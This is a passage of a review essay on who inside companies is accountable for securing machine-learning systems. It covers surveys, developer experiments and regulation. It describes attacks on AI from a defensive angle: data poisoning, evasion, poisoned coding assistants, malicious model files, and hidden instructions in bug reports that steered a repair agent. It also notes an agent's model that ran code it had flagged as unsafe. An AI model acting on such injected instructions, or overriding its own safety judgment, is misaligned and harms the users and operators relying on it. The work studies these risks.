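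Zeltser and Yu's higher figure makes sense because their question was narrower. Their invitation described it as who decides how an organisation secures AI, which is closer to a CISO's usual work than deciding what AI the company should use. At the invented bank, the CIO might be accountable for the decision to score applicants with a model, while the CISO is accountable for protecting the model from theft. The bank would then be counted under the CIO in PwC's survey and under the CISO in Zeltser and Yu's. Their answer also included "central security leadership", which is broader than one executive.

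Reporting lines make the categories even less distinct. In IANS's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026), 64% of 662 CISOs said they reported to IT leadership. Where the CISO works for the CIO, the CIO may be accountable for AI governance while the CISO's staff do much of the work, so respondents could reasonably name either one.

IANS found that 14% to 19% of companies have no single accountable executive, either because several leaders share the job or because nobody has it. Zeltser and Yu report those two cases separately, and the comparable combined figure is about 25%. This is somewhat higher than IANS's figure, even though companies have had CISOs to make security decisions for much longer than they have had AI governance.

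The higher share may reflect who responded. IANS surveyed CISOs, who may know of arrangements their staff have not heard of. Zeltser and Yu's survey was open to anyone who came across it, so its percentages do not represent companies in general. Zeltser had asked readers to pass it on to a peer "who owns AI security". If many did, the survey would have missed some companies with no such person, and the true share without an owner could be even higher.

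ISACA polled many people who were not executives, which probably explains why a fifth of respondents did not know who was accountable. Respondents in junior roles might also have answered "the executives" without knowing which one. Infosecurity Magazine's account refers sometimes to who manages AI applications and sometimes to who is accountable for them, so some of the 13% who named the CISO may have meant the person who manages the applications.

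Surveys of CISOs also leave out companies without one. The consulting firm Deloitte found that 49% of the organisations in its 2026 survey had a CISO role, up from 31% in 2023. If about half of all companies had a CISO, and 18% of those made the CISO accountable for AI governance, then CISOs would be accountable for it at about 9% of all companies. This figure is only illustrative, because Deloitte and IANS surveyed different organisations and some companies have a head of security with another title.

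Even after these adjustments, no executive is the usual owner. For AI governance, no executive's share exceeds 38% in any of IANS's size groups or in PwC's survey, so a data scientist who changes employers cannot assume that an executive in the same role will be accountable at the new company.

### Whether a clear owner makes AI safer

The same two firms surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 about how well they expected to manage AI risk over the next 24 months. According to IANS (2026), 74% of the optimists said that their company had clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. IANS recommends that companies establish clear ownership, but the survey doesn't show that this makes them more secure, because it measured CISOs' expectations.

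IANS measured how optimistic CISOs felt about the future. It did not compare the two groups' attacks, losses or test results, so their optimism may be mistaken. The optimism was also not closely related to how the CISOs rated their present risk, which IANS's research director called one of the biggest surprises in the data.

The same person also answered both questions, so a CISO who was happy at work might have described everything more favourably. The other differences between the groups make this plausible:

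| What the CISO reported | Optimists | Pessimists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined ownership of AI governance | 74% | 40% | 34 points |
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% | 32 points |
| Security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% | 32 points |
| CISO owns the AI security budget | 81% | 50% | 31 points |

Optimists and pessimists differ by almost the same amount on four quite different things, so one underlying condition, such as a cheerful temperament or a well-run company, may affect them all. Temperament is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because cheerful people would presumably also have overrated the maturity of their AI security, and the two groups differed by only 12 points on that. But if good management produces both clear ownership and confidence, naming an owner at a badly run company might achieve little.

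The 34-point difference is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If the 113 CISOs were split evenly between optimists and pessimists, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, and larger if the split were uneven.

Zeltser and Yu's evidence is somewhat more concrete because they asked about protective measures. Respondents whose organisations had not established accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations have not yet deliberately decided how to secure AI. But the comparison depends on a group of fewer than 40 people, one in eight of about 300. A company that hardly uses AI would also have little reason to make someone accountable for securing it or to buy dedicated controls. And organisations without dedicated controls may still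 protect their AI, since respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had.

Incident counts can be a misleading measure of security, though they seem better than counts of controls. Cognizant's *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), a poll of 201 senior security leaders in the United States, found the most AI-related incidents at organisations where a CISO led the security function. Cognizant, which sells technology services, thinks these organisations are better at detecting and reporting incidents, not easier to attack.

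That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens Cognizant's conclusion from the same poll that good visibility into AI systems lowers incident rates. If seeing more leads to more reported incidents, as Cognizant argues about CISOs, then companies with good visibility should also report more. Better visibility may prevent some incidents and reveal others, and a count of reported incidents cannot separate the two effects.

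### Skills and resources

Pentera, which sells software that tests a company's defences by simulating attacks, asked 300 US CISOs and senior security leaders what hindered them in securing AI infrastructure. One of Pentera's directors reported the results in an article in The Hacker News. Half of the respondents named a lack of internal expertise, 48% limited visibility into how their company used AI, 36% a lack of suitable tools and 17% the budget. The gap between expertise and visibility is too small to show which problem is more common, but respondents named both much more often than the budget.

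This result is convenient for Pentera, because a customer with money but few experts is a good prospect for automated testing. The article also recommends that companies improve how they check their security controls. The respondents may still have been right about their own teams. But a company that commissions a survey can choose which obstacles to ask about and which answers to publicise, so the broad order of the answers is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

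In a survey by Proofpoint (2026), which sells protection against email attacks and data loss, 79% of CISOs agreed that they were expected to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise. According to TechCentral.ie's *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*, the research firm Censuswide surveyed 100 CISOs in each of 16 countries. The sample of 1,600 is large, but the statement is easy to agree with. Few managers think that their resources have grown in proportion to their duties, and a CISO could agree because they lacked money, expertise or both. Proofpoint's UK announcement adds "in the next two years" to the statement, so some CISOs may have been describing what they expected rather than what had already happened.

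Proofpoint's business may also have influenced which risks the survey covered. Many of the survey's findings concern employees who put confidential data into chatbots, a problem Proofpoint's products address. A CISO who worries about that may still have the resources to protect a fraud-detection model, or may not have thought about the model at all.

Only 17% of Pentera's respondents complained about the budget, which seems to conflict with the other survey's findings on money. The two results can both be right if companies have money for AI security but cannot find people who know how to spend it well. In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected their cybersecurity budget to grow. Budgets can also grow more slowly than the workload. Of the 662 CISOs IANS surveyed between April and November 2025, 52% said the scope of their work was no longer fully manageable.

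AI has made that scope wider. For a report on pay published in December 2026, IANS and Artico Search distinguished seven AI responsibilities that a CISO may own, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Highest Paid US CISOs Earn Seven Times the Median Salary* (2026) lists:

- setting the rules for AI security
- teaching employees about the dangers
- watching for incidents and handling them
- managing the risks that suppliers bring in
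- managing AI risk overall and checking that safeguards work
- complying with laws and regulations on AI
- making sure that the company develops its own AI securely

CISOs who owned more of them were more likely to get a large raise. According to IT Brew's *CISOs who switched jobs saw larger raises this year* (2026), 19% of those who owned all seven got a raise of more than 10%, compared with 9% of those who owned three or four.

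Security chiefs seem to have become more familiar with attacks on models. In 2020, only five of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML). In PwC's survey, half of the security leaders identified attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest gaps in preparedness, more than chose any other threat, and 52% of security and risk leaders ranked data poisoning among the attacks they were least prepared for. But ranking a threat in a survey takes much less knowledge than defending against it. PwC's categories are also confusing. It lists poisoning as an "AI-enabled" attack, although an attacker can poison a model without using AI, for example by typing false records into a spreadsheet.

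Pentera's respondents described the expertise available for securing AI infrastructure, probably meaning mostly that of their security staff. Courses for those staff might help with stolen model files and badly protected servers, but they wouldn't change how a data scientist who has never heard of evasion trains a model. None of the skills figures measures how much the people who build the models know.

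### What executives can know about machine-learning teams

Executives can report reliably on formal arrangements, such as who holds a title, who controls a budget and whether the company has a written policy, but less reliably on what happens several levels below them. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of organisations had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested the security of their AI systems. The testing figure depends on what the CISO has heard. Data scientists may have tested a model without telling the security team, or a CISO may have counted a test of the office chatbot.

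CISOs' answers about visibility also vary with the question. In Pentera's survey, 67% reported limited visibility into how their organisation used AI, and none claimed full visibility. By contrast, most of Proofpoint's respondents said they had visibility and control over sensitive data across their systems, including AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs*. About 86% believed their controls were adequate for AI and other modern ways of working, yet more than 75% feared that employees were using AI in ways that could expose company data. Some CISOs must have held both views. They may have thought the controls were as good as could be expected, or been more willing to admit a worry about employees than a fault in their own department.

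Help Net Security's *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (2026) reports that DNSFilter, which sells internet traffic filtering, compared survey answers with network traffic. Only 0.5% of survey respondents said their employees used more than ten AI tools for work, but traffic from more than 43,000 North American organisations showed that 15.2% connected to more than ten AI vendors over two business days. DNSFilter calls this about 30 times the reported rate.

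The usual survey answer was about right, since 55.3% of respondents said three to five tools and the typical organisation connected to five vendors. The survey mainly missed the organisations with very many tools. The two sources also measured slightly different things, because a device can contact a vendor without anyone using its product for work, and the respondents did not necessarily work at the organisations whose traffic DNSFilter measured. The people who approved budgets were the least concerned about AI spending that nobody could track, which is more relevant to accountability than the tool counts. Practitioners knew that someone had bought the tools but could not see the details.

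Networks keep records of which chatbots people use, but the bank's CISO has no comparable record of whether the data engineer looked for invented people in the broker's file or only checked that the columns were complete. The CISO could truthfully report in a survey that the bank has a head of AI security, an approved policy and a governance committee, even if no one had looked for invented people.

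An arrangement that is clear to an executive may also be unknown to the people it covers. In ISACA's poll, a fifth of the professionals did not know who was accountable for AI applications. Executives, in turn, depend on how well the ML team understands a risk when they ask about it. P15, an interviewee in Mink and colleagues' study, thought that evasion required a break-in. If a CISO had asked P15 whether outsiders could manipulate the model, P15 would probably have said no in good faith, and the CISO would have had little reason to order a test.

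## Experiments and project records on how developers learn and behave

P15 would have given a CISO a sincere but wrong answer about the model, so evidence that does not depend on practitioners' beliefs is useful. Researchers get it by giving developers a programming task and inspecting the code, or by reading what developers post about problems in their own projects. Most of the experiments concern ordinary software flaws, such as badly stored passwords, rather than attacks on models. But ML practitioners write a lot of ordinary code around their models, and someone who forgets about security when building a login page may also forget about it when training a model.

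### From Stack Overflow to AI assistants

Before AI assistants, programmers often turned to Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answer questions, frequently with code to copy. In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether the source of an answer affected the security of developers' code. They surveyed 295 developers of apps for Google's Play store and had 54 Android developers write code in a laboratory. Developers limited to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books, according to the summary by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026).

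Naiakshina and colleagues studied how developers store passwords and found that copying and pasting code improved security. Whether copying helps or harms seems to depend on what developers copy.

Developers now often ask an AI assistant for help. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers, three of them ML engineers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants said that AI chat had largely replaced Stack Overflow, documentation, YouTube tutorials and blogs, although one participant still tried Google first for simple problems.

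Data scientists who get working code from an assistant may be less likely to come across adversarial machine learning (AML) by chance. Several of Mink and colleagues' interviewees had heard of it only because they happened on a blog post or podcast. An assistant could also explain evasion better than most blogs, but only to someone who thought to ask. Bappy and colleagues did not ask about attacks on models, so we cannot tell from their interviews which effect is larger.

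### Leaving security until the review

After the interview, 14 of the 15 engineers did some programming with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models. They could add a profile page to a website, start a new project or fix a program that sometimes put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. The instructions did not mention security.

None of the 14 mentioned it in their first request to the assistant either, although one passage of the paper gives the number as 12. Only two found a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code would let any user change another user's profile. The other finished the task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one the engineer had not thought of.

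Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI coding assistants shift security work from writing code to reviewing it, so developers react to flaws instead of preventing them. One participant admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools", and no longer read the code line by line. The researchers mainly blame the tools' design, which encourages users to describe what a program should do but not what it should never allow.

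The study is better evidence of how these engineers work now than of whether AI assistants changed how they work. Nobody did the tasks without an assistant, and the researchers had not observed the same people in earlier years, so some of the engineers may always have left security until the end. The participants disagreed about whether AI had made them less aware of security. One was satisfied with his result as an exercise but said he would not have been satisfied with it at work.

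The gap between knowledge and behaviour is harder to dismiss. Some participants did not ask the assistant to avoid specific vulnerabilities they had just described in an interview about security. In an earlier study of 20 students who wrote code to store passwords, Naiakshina and colleagues also found that some understood the security concepts but did not apply them. A test of what data scientists know after a course could therefore overstate how much of it they will apply.

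Bappy and colleagues also found doubt about who is responsible for code that an assistant wrote. One engineer said, "I'm not sure who's responsible." Another accepted responsibility ("If something is insecure, that's on me"), and a third relied on the team ("That's what code review is for"). The researchers do not count how many people held each view, so the doubt may be rare. It would matter most where the developer leaves security to the reviewer and the reviewer assumes the assistant dealt with it. One participant thought the assistant "should know about these things better than me".

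### Whether assistants make code more secure

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 44 professional developers recruited through the website Freelancer. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a popular AI coding assistant, and another without any AI. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program count the unread messages in someone's Gmail account with the owner's permission. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one was done with Copilot, so that practice and tiredness would not distort the comparison.

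Copilot helped people write code that worked, especially on the harder Gmail task, but did not significantly improve security. The researchers had told everyone that they would judge the code on security, yet only two of the 44 mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Many also did not notice that their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later wrote security-focused requests themselves, Copilot avoided some but not all of the mistakes.

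Jost and colleagues recruited 159 developers through Upwork for a larger experiment. They assigned the developers to work with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, and asked all of them to pay attention to security. The developers built part of a website where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers gave each website one point for each of five common types of flaw it avoided.

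The security of the three groups' code did not differ significantly, and people trusted the paid version of Gemini no more than the free one. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code whether or not they had Gemini. Bappy and colleagues found no clear link between security and how long people had worked, but their participants had only one to five years' experience, compared with one to 40 in the larger experiment. They also placed two people with two years' experience in the group meant for those who started work before 2022, so their comparison of generations is unreliable.

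Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Sandoval, Perry and Asare, each with colleagues, tested Copilot or Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Security of the code, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | At most 10% more serious flaws |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Less secure, and participants overrated it |
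| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | More secure on a harder problem, no difference on an easier one |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini | No significant difference |

Assistants may still have an effect, even though Jost and colleagues found no significant difference. The researchers chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished, seven of them for using AI after being told not to. Of the 159 who remained, all but one commonly used AI tools, so the group without AI had to work without tools they were used to.

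Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. Copilot, for example, ran on GPT-4o when Mousavi and colleagues tested it. A current assistant might add protections that nobody requested, so developers' failure to mention security would do less harm. Developers may still leave security out of their requests, since this happened both in this experiment and among the engineers who used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

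An attacker can also target the coding assistant. In a study of 30 professional developers by Oh and colleagues, summarised by Jost and colleagues, those given an assistant poisoned to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure code. This machine-learning attack can affect developers who don't build models, so a security team that checks only the models its company trains could miss it.

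Timely security reminders seem to help developers. Serafini and colleagues (2025) altered ChatGPT's answers to recommend insecure methods. According to Bappy and colleagues, developers often trusted these answers, but used less of the insecure code when the researchers added security prompts and guidelines. A similar reminder could prompt a data engineer to check where a file came from before a model trains on it. Unlike an annual course, it would reach the engineer while they could still decide whether to use the file.

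### A hacking contest about poisoning

Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag exercises to teach adversarial machine learning and tested them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, whom they paid $50 each. Most were master's students, ten specialised in information security, and 14 had taken part in capture-the-flag contests before. Only two listed artificial intelligence as a specialty, and two listed data science.

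Students had 15 minutes for each exercise. In the first, they typed sentences into a program that learned to recognise six categories of product, until its confidence in every category passed 80%. The exercise shows that a model can learn from whatever its users type, but it involves no attack. In the second, a poisoning exercise, students had to make a bakery's chatbot misidentify the best-selling cookie. They received the training data and a description of how the system worked, which is more than most outsiders would have.

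Twelve of the 15 solved the first exercise, but nobody solved the second. Even so, 53% said 15 minutes had been enough for it.

The researchers evaluated the exercises mainly by asking students for their opinions before and after. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security, and more thought contests were a good way to learn about subjects such as machine learning. Interest in machine learning stayed the same, and enthusiasm for contests as a way to learn about security fell slightly.

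These changes may be due mostly to spending an hour on the subject. The study had no control group that attended a lecture or read an article instead, and the students gave their second set of ratings to the people who had made the exercises. Kakkad and colleagues did not test whether anyone could defend a model better afterwards. The closest thing to a measure of skill was whether students solved the poisoning exercise, and all 15 failed, though they may still have learned that such attacks exist.

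The paper also reports a link between students' educational background and how much they liked contests as a way to learn about security (p = .006). This p-value needs checking too, because it comes from the same statistical test that the researchers miscalculated in their survey of professionals.

Nine of the students had learned about attacks on websites from earlier contests, and nine about cryptography, but only one had learned about AML. This may help explain why none of the professionals mentioned contests as a source of knowledge about AML. Contests can be useful to working engineers. One of Bappy and colleagues' participants used them, along with blogs, to keep up with common flaws, and said this helped him spot mistakes in an assistant's code. But those were ordinary software flaws, and Kakkad and colleagues tried their own exercises on "security or CTF enthusiasts" rather than practitioners.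 These enthusiasts needed much less persuading than a data scientist who considers security a separate field.

### Settings and labels that promise safety

Practitioners also learn about security from the wording of their tools. Some ML libraries have settings to reduce the risk from malicious model files. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* studied how people reacted to such settings by showing 62 respondents short pieces of code without telling them that the survey was about security. The analysis covered the 53 who had loaded or shared models.

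Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be loading someone else's model with each of four pieces of code, and explained any discomfort. Two pieces used Keras and differed only in whether a setting called "safe mode" was on. The other two used PyTorch, with a setting that loads only a model's learned numbers, so the user has to get the rest of the model separately.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about malicious code, off | Worried about malicious code, on |
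|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras "safe mode" | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch "weights only" | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Of the 53 people, eight still listed malicious code as a concern when Keras's safe mode was on. Four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, although only nine of the 53 were specialists. More than 90% of the non-specialists did not list malicious code as a concern with safe mode on.

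Some extra confidence was reasonable, because safe mode does block a well-known method of attack. But the researchers then examined Keras and Skops, another tool that stores models in a way designed to be secure, and found six previously unknown flaws that could each let a malicious file run an attacker's code despite the protection. The developers have since fixed all six, but the fixes protect only people who update. After a Keras release with important security fixes, people still downloaded some 2023 versions more often than most newer ones.

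It was also unclear who was responsible for the repairs. Google's security team, which handles such reports for Keras, declined to fix one of the flaws and said that nobody should rely on safe mode for that level of protection. It referred the researchers to Keras's own developers, who fixed the flaw. A data scientist who saw only the word "safe" would not have known that the experts disagreed about what protection the mode was meant to provide.

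Labels on model libraries had a similar effect. Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a site such as Hugging Face, which scans files for threats. Several weeks after the six flaws had become public, the researchers uploaded a malicious test file for each one, with Hugging Face's permission. The site labelled three files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and the sixth never got a final label. None of the site's scanners could properly check the two files labelled "Safe". The scanners also marked some harmless files as unsafe, which could lead users to ignore the warnings.

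Six files are too few to estimate how often the scanners miss a threat, but they show that "Safe" can mean no scanner was able to check the file. The security analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study placed similar trust in popular ML libraries.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the word "safe" from the effect of the protection itself, because the Keras and PyTorch settings also work differently. Researchers could isolate the word's effect by showing people the same setting under a neutral name. Respondents also only judged code snippets on a screen. At work, some might check a file's source regardless of the setting's name, and others might load the file without looking at the setting.

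### Problems that developers report

Developers often discuss security problems in public long before anyone enters them in an official database. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and from GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. They used keywords and a language model trained for the purpose to pick out 312,868 posts that seemed to be about security. Only 320 of these, about one in a thousand, mentioned an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

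The researchers then read a sample of 753 posts and labelled every security issue and proposed solution. They sorted the labels into four themes. A post could have several labels, so the figures are counts of mentions, not posts.

| Theme | Example of an issue | Issues | Solutions | Solutions per 100 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | A model file that can run harmful code | 945 | 369 | 39 |
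| External tools | An outdated package with a known flaw | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Model | Hidden instructions that manipulate a language model | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | Training data with links to malicious websites | 77 | 6 | 8 |

The researchers counted suggestions and general advice as solutions, along with finished repairs, so the last column does not show the share of issues that were fixed. A solution from one theme also often dealt with an issue from another. When developers discussed manipulated images that could deceive a model, for example, the proposed remedy was an ordinary software check on the input. Nguyen and colleagues give no overall share of issues with a workable fix, but they conclude that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect.

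To address problems with models, developers mostly rewrote the instructions given to a language model or filtered its output, without changing the model itself. Nguyen and colleagues say that researchers' defences, such as adversarial training, have not yet become practical tools for industry. This is only partly true, since the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has existed for years. Poor publicity may explain some of the gap between research and practice.

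Many companies would not count a large part of the software theme as security. The most common type of issue, with 325 mentions, was incompatibility between files, programs or hardware, which can crash a system. Nguyen and colleagues included accidents in their definition of security, but the bank's security team would probably send such a problem back to the ML engineer. Unsafe file loading had 85 mentions, more than manipulated inputs and badly designed prompts combined, which had 63.

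The sample also gives Hugging Face too much weight. Hugging Face supplied almost half of the 753 posts but less than 3% of the full collection, so the combined figures do not represent the discussions as a whole. While drawing the sample, the researchers discarded 13% of the posts they looked at as not about security, so the total of 312,868 is probably too high.

More important, developers can report only what they notice. Reporting can work well when an attack leaves visible traces, as it did with Ultralytics, a package of image-recognition models. Attackers released versions that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Developers noticed that the published package did not match its public source code, other projects reported mining on their own systems, and the main discussion drew more than 150 responses and other interactions. The invented people in the broker's file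 would not have raised this kind of alarm. The small number of posts about data may mean that attacks on data are rare, that few people detect them, or that companies such as the bank do not discuss them in public.

### Agents that rely on the model or the user

In a penetration test, a company lets specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research tested two commercial AI agent products in 2025. One product repaired faults in software, and customers used the other to build their own agents. In both, the testers could run their own commands on the computers that hosted the agents. After the tests, the team asked the developers what they had expected to keep the systems safe.

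The developers of the repair agent had relied partly on users' approval, saying that users who asked it to deal with a reported fault were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers showed that a report could contain malicious instructions invisible to its human reader, so users might consent to actions they knew nothing about. Some of the IBM developers whom Lee, He and colleagues interviewed also relied on users' approval, so their products could have the same weakness.

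The second product was for experimentation, and its developers assumed that customers would add safeguards before deploying an agent. The language model was not a dependable safeguard either. In one test, it identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

The repair agent's developers had also trusted their company's existing cloud security, which had protected other applications. That security raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from inside a trusted system. The developers believed that the security team was monitoring the agent, and the security team might have believed so too, but neither group had adapted the monitoring to software that an outsider could steer.

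Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers often leave security to the language model, by giving it vague instructions, or to users who cannot fully judge the risks. Two products are a narrow basis for generalizing about developers, and the paper gives more evidence that developers rely on users than that they rely on the model. But the developers' explanations are unusually informative because the testers could compare them with what had just happened to the product.

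The researchers want toolmakers to supply ready-made protections, such as a sealed-off environment for running an agent's code, so that developers don't have to become experts in prompt injection. In February 2026 they examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant whose developers had added many layers of defence. Its permissions depended on several overlapping sets of rules, and the researchers warned that users could weaken the protection by mistake.

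## What laws, standards and official guidance assign

The repair agent's developers assumed that their company's security team was monitoring it. A law or standard could prevent such misunderstandings by requiring companies to name the person who secures a model. Most current laws and standards make the company as a whole responsible, although several require it to record who does what.

### The EU AI Act

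The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts most of its duties on providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system and sell it or use it under their own name. Companies that only use a system are deployers and have fewer duties. If the invented bank operated in the EU, it would be both a provider and a deployer, because it built its scoring model for its own use. The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

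Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make those systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter how they behave. It names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, which make up most of adversarial machine learning, and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate". The article does not mention any employee, team or executive.

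Article 17 comes closer to assigning the work. It requires providers to have a quality management system with an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but the company decides who gets which responsibility. The framework covers security mainly through the provider's methods for meeting the Act's technical requirements, not as a separate item on its list of required subjects. A company could therefore probably comply without saying who tests for evasion. Banks can also satisfy most of Article 17 by following existing EU rules on their internal governance.

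Deployers must assign human oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At the bank, these might be loan officers who can overrule a score. They might notice a strange run of approvals, but this duty doesn't require them to know what poisoning is.

These rules do not yet apply to the bank. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The date for AI in regulated products such as machinery is August 2028. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), another law firm, lists nine main changes, and none concerns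 the cybersecurity duty in Article 15, so that duty seems to have been postponed but not otherwise changed.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to carry out adversarial testing and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act again does not specify how companies should divide this work internally. However, companies that sign the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 commit to defining responsibilities for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation and to giving those responsible enough resources.

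The Act's only general training duty is Article 4, on AI literacy. Since February 2025, it has required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who deal with AI systems know enough about them. The 2026 amendment changed this article too. Under a compromise text from May 2026, companies take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee a specific level for each individual, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Even the original wording did not mention attacks on models, so a data scientist who did not know about evasion attacks would probably still count as highly literate in AI.

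### Voluntary codes and standards

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old data and models. Under the first, on awareness, organisations should include AI security in their cybersecurity training, tailor it to people's roles, and teach developers secure coding and design techniques specific to AI. Such training would fill the gap that Mink and colleagues found in companies' compliance training.

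The code assigns duties to developers, system operators and data custodians, terms that mostly describe organisations rather than individual jobs. A developer is whoever creates or adapts a model, and a system operator is whoever deploys it. The bank would be all three, and the broker might also be a data custodian. The code would therefore not specify whether the bank's data engineer or its ML engineer should look for invented people.

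ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and groups. A company can follow it voluntarily, and a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide from January 2023, calls for documented roles and lines of communication that are clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation. It also calls for staff and partners to be trained in AI risk management, and for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The framework covers fairness, safety, privacy and other risks as well as security, so a company could train everyone only in fairness and believe it had met the training item.

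ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI in an organisation. Top management must assign responsibilities and authority and tell people about them. The standard's guidance suggests security as an area that may need an assigned role. The organisation must also make sure staff whose work affects its AI performance are competent, through education, training or experience. Outside auditors can certify a company after examining how it manages AI, but they do not have to attack a model to test whether it resists evasion.

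| Document | Does it say who inside the company? | Does it require training? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider must set out the responsibilities of management and staff | For people who oversee the system | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No | No | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | No | General AI literacy, with no set level per person in the May 2026 text | Yes |
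| UK code and ETSI standard | No, only broad groups such as developers | Yes, in AI security, tailored to roles | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Documented roles, with executives responsible for risk decisions | Yes, in AI risk management | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management must assign roles | Staff must be competent, and training is one way | No, unless a contract requires it |

A voluntary code contains the most specific training requirement, while the binding literacy duty lets companies decide almost all of the subject matter. Most of the practitioner interviews took place before the British code and ISO/IEC 42001 existed, so the interviews cannot show whether the codes work. NIST's framework aims for roles to be clear throughout the organisation, but in ISACA's more recent poll, some respondents did not know who was accountable for AI. The poll did not separate companies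 that follow the framework from those that do not.

### What cloud suppliers secure

Many companies build or run models on cloud suppliers' computers. These suppliers publish shared-responsibility models, which divide the work of securing a system between supplier and customer. Amazon calls its share security "of" the cloud and the customer's share security "in" the cloud.

For AI, Microsoft distinguishes three layers: the platform, which includes the model and the computers it runs on; the application built around the model; and people's use of the application. Amazon distinguishes five situations, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, and the customer's share grows along the way. In simplified form, the division looks like this:

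| What needs protection | Hosted model, used through an API | Own model, trained on rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Supplier | Supplier |
| Operating system and ML software | Supplier | Mostly customer |
| Model and training data | Supplier | Customer |
| Application, instructions and connected tools | Customer | Customer |
| User accounts and the data people enter | Mostly customer | Customer |

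When a customer fine-tunes a supplier's model by training it further, the supplier secures the original model and the customer has to check the data it adds. Managed training services move some work, such as patching the operating system, from the customer to the supplier.

If the bank rented a language model for its customer assistant, the supplier would guard the model file and its training data. The bank would decide which customer records the assistant could look up and whether it could change them, and those decisions would largely determine how much damage a prompt injection could do. The supplier could filter out some hostile instructions but would not know which instructions the bank considers legitimate.

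The bank remains responsible for much more of the security work on its scoring model. The cloud company protects the hardware, but it has no duty to notice that several hundred people in the broker's file do not exist. One of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents relied on default security, which could protect a training file from theft even if the file was poisoned.

Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished AI applications, for which it takes on the largest share of the responsibility. This advice is sensible for a company with few specialists, though it also favours Microsoft's own products. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

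None of these arrangements divides the customer's share among its employees. The cloud administrator, the data scientist and the manager who signed the contract might each read the table and assume that "customer" meant one of the others.

### How OpenSSF divides the work

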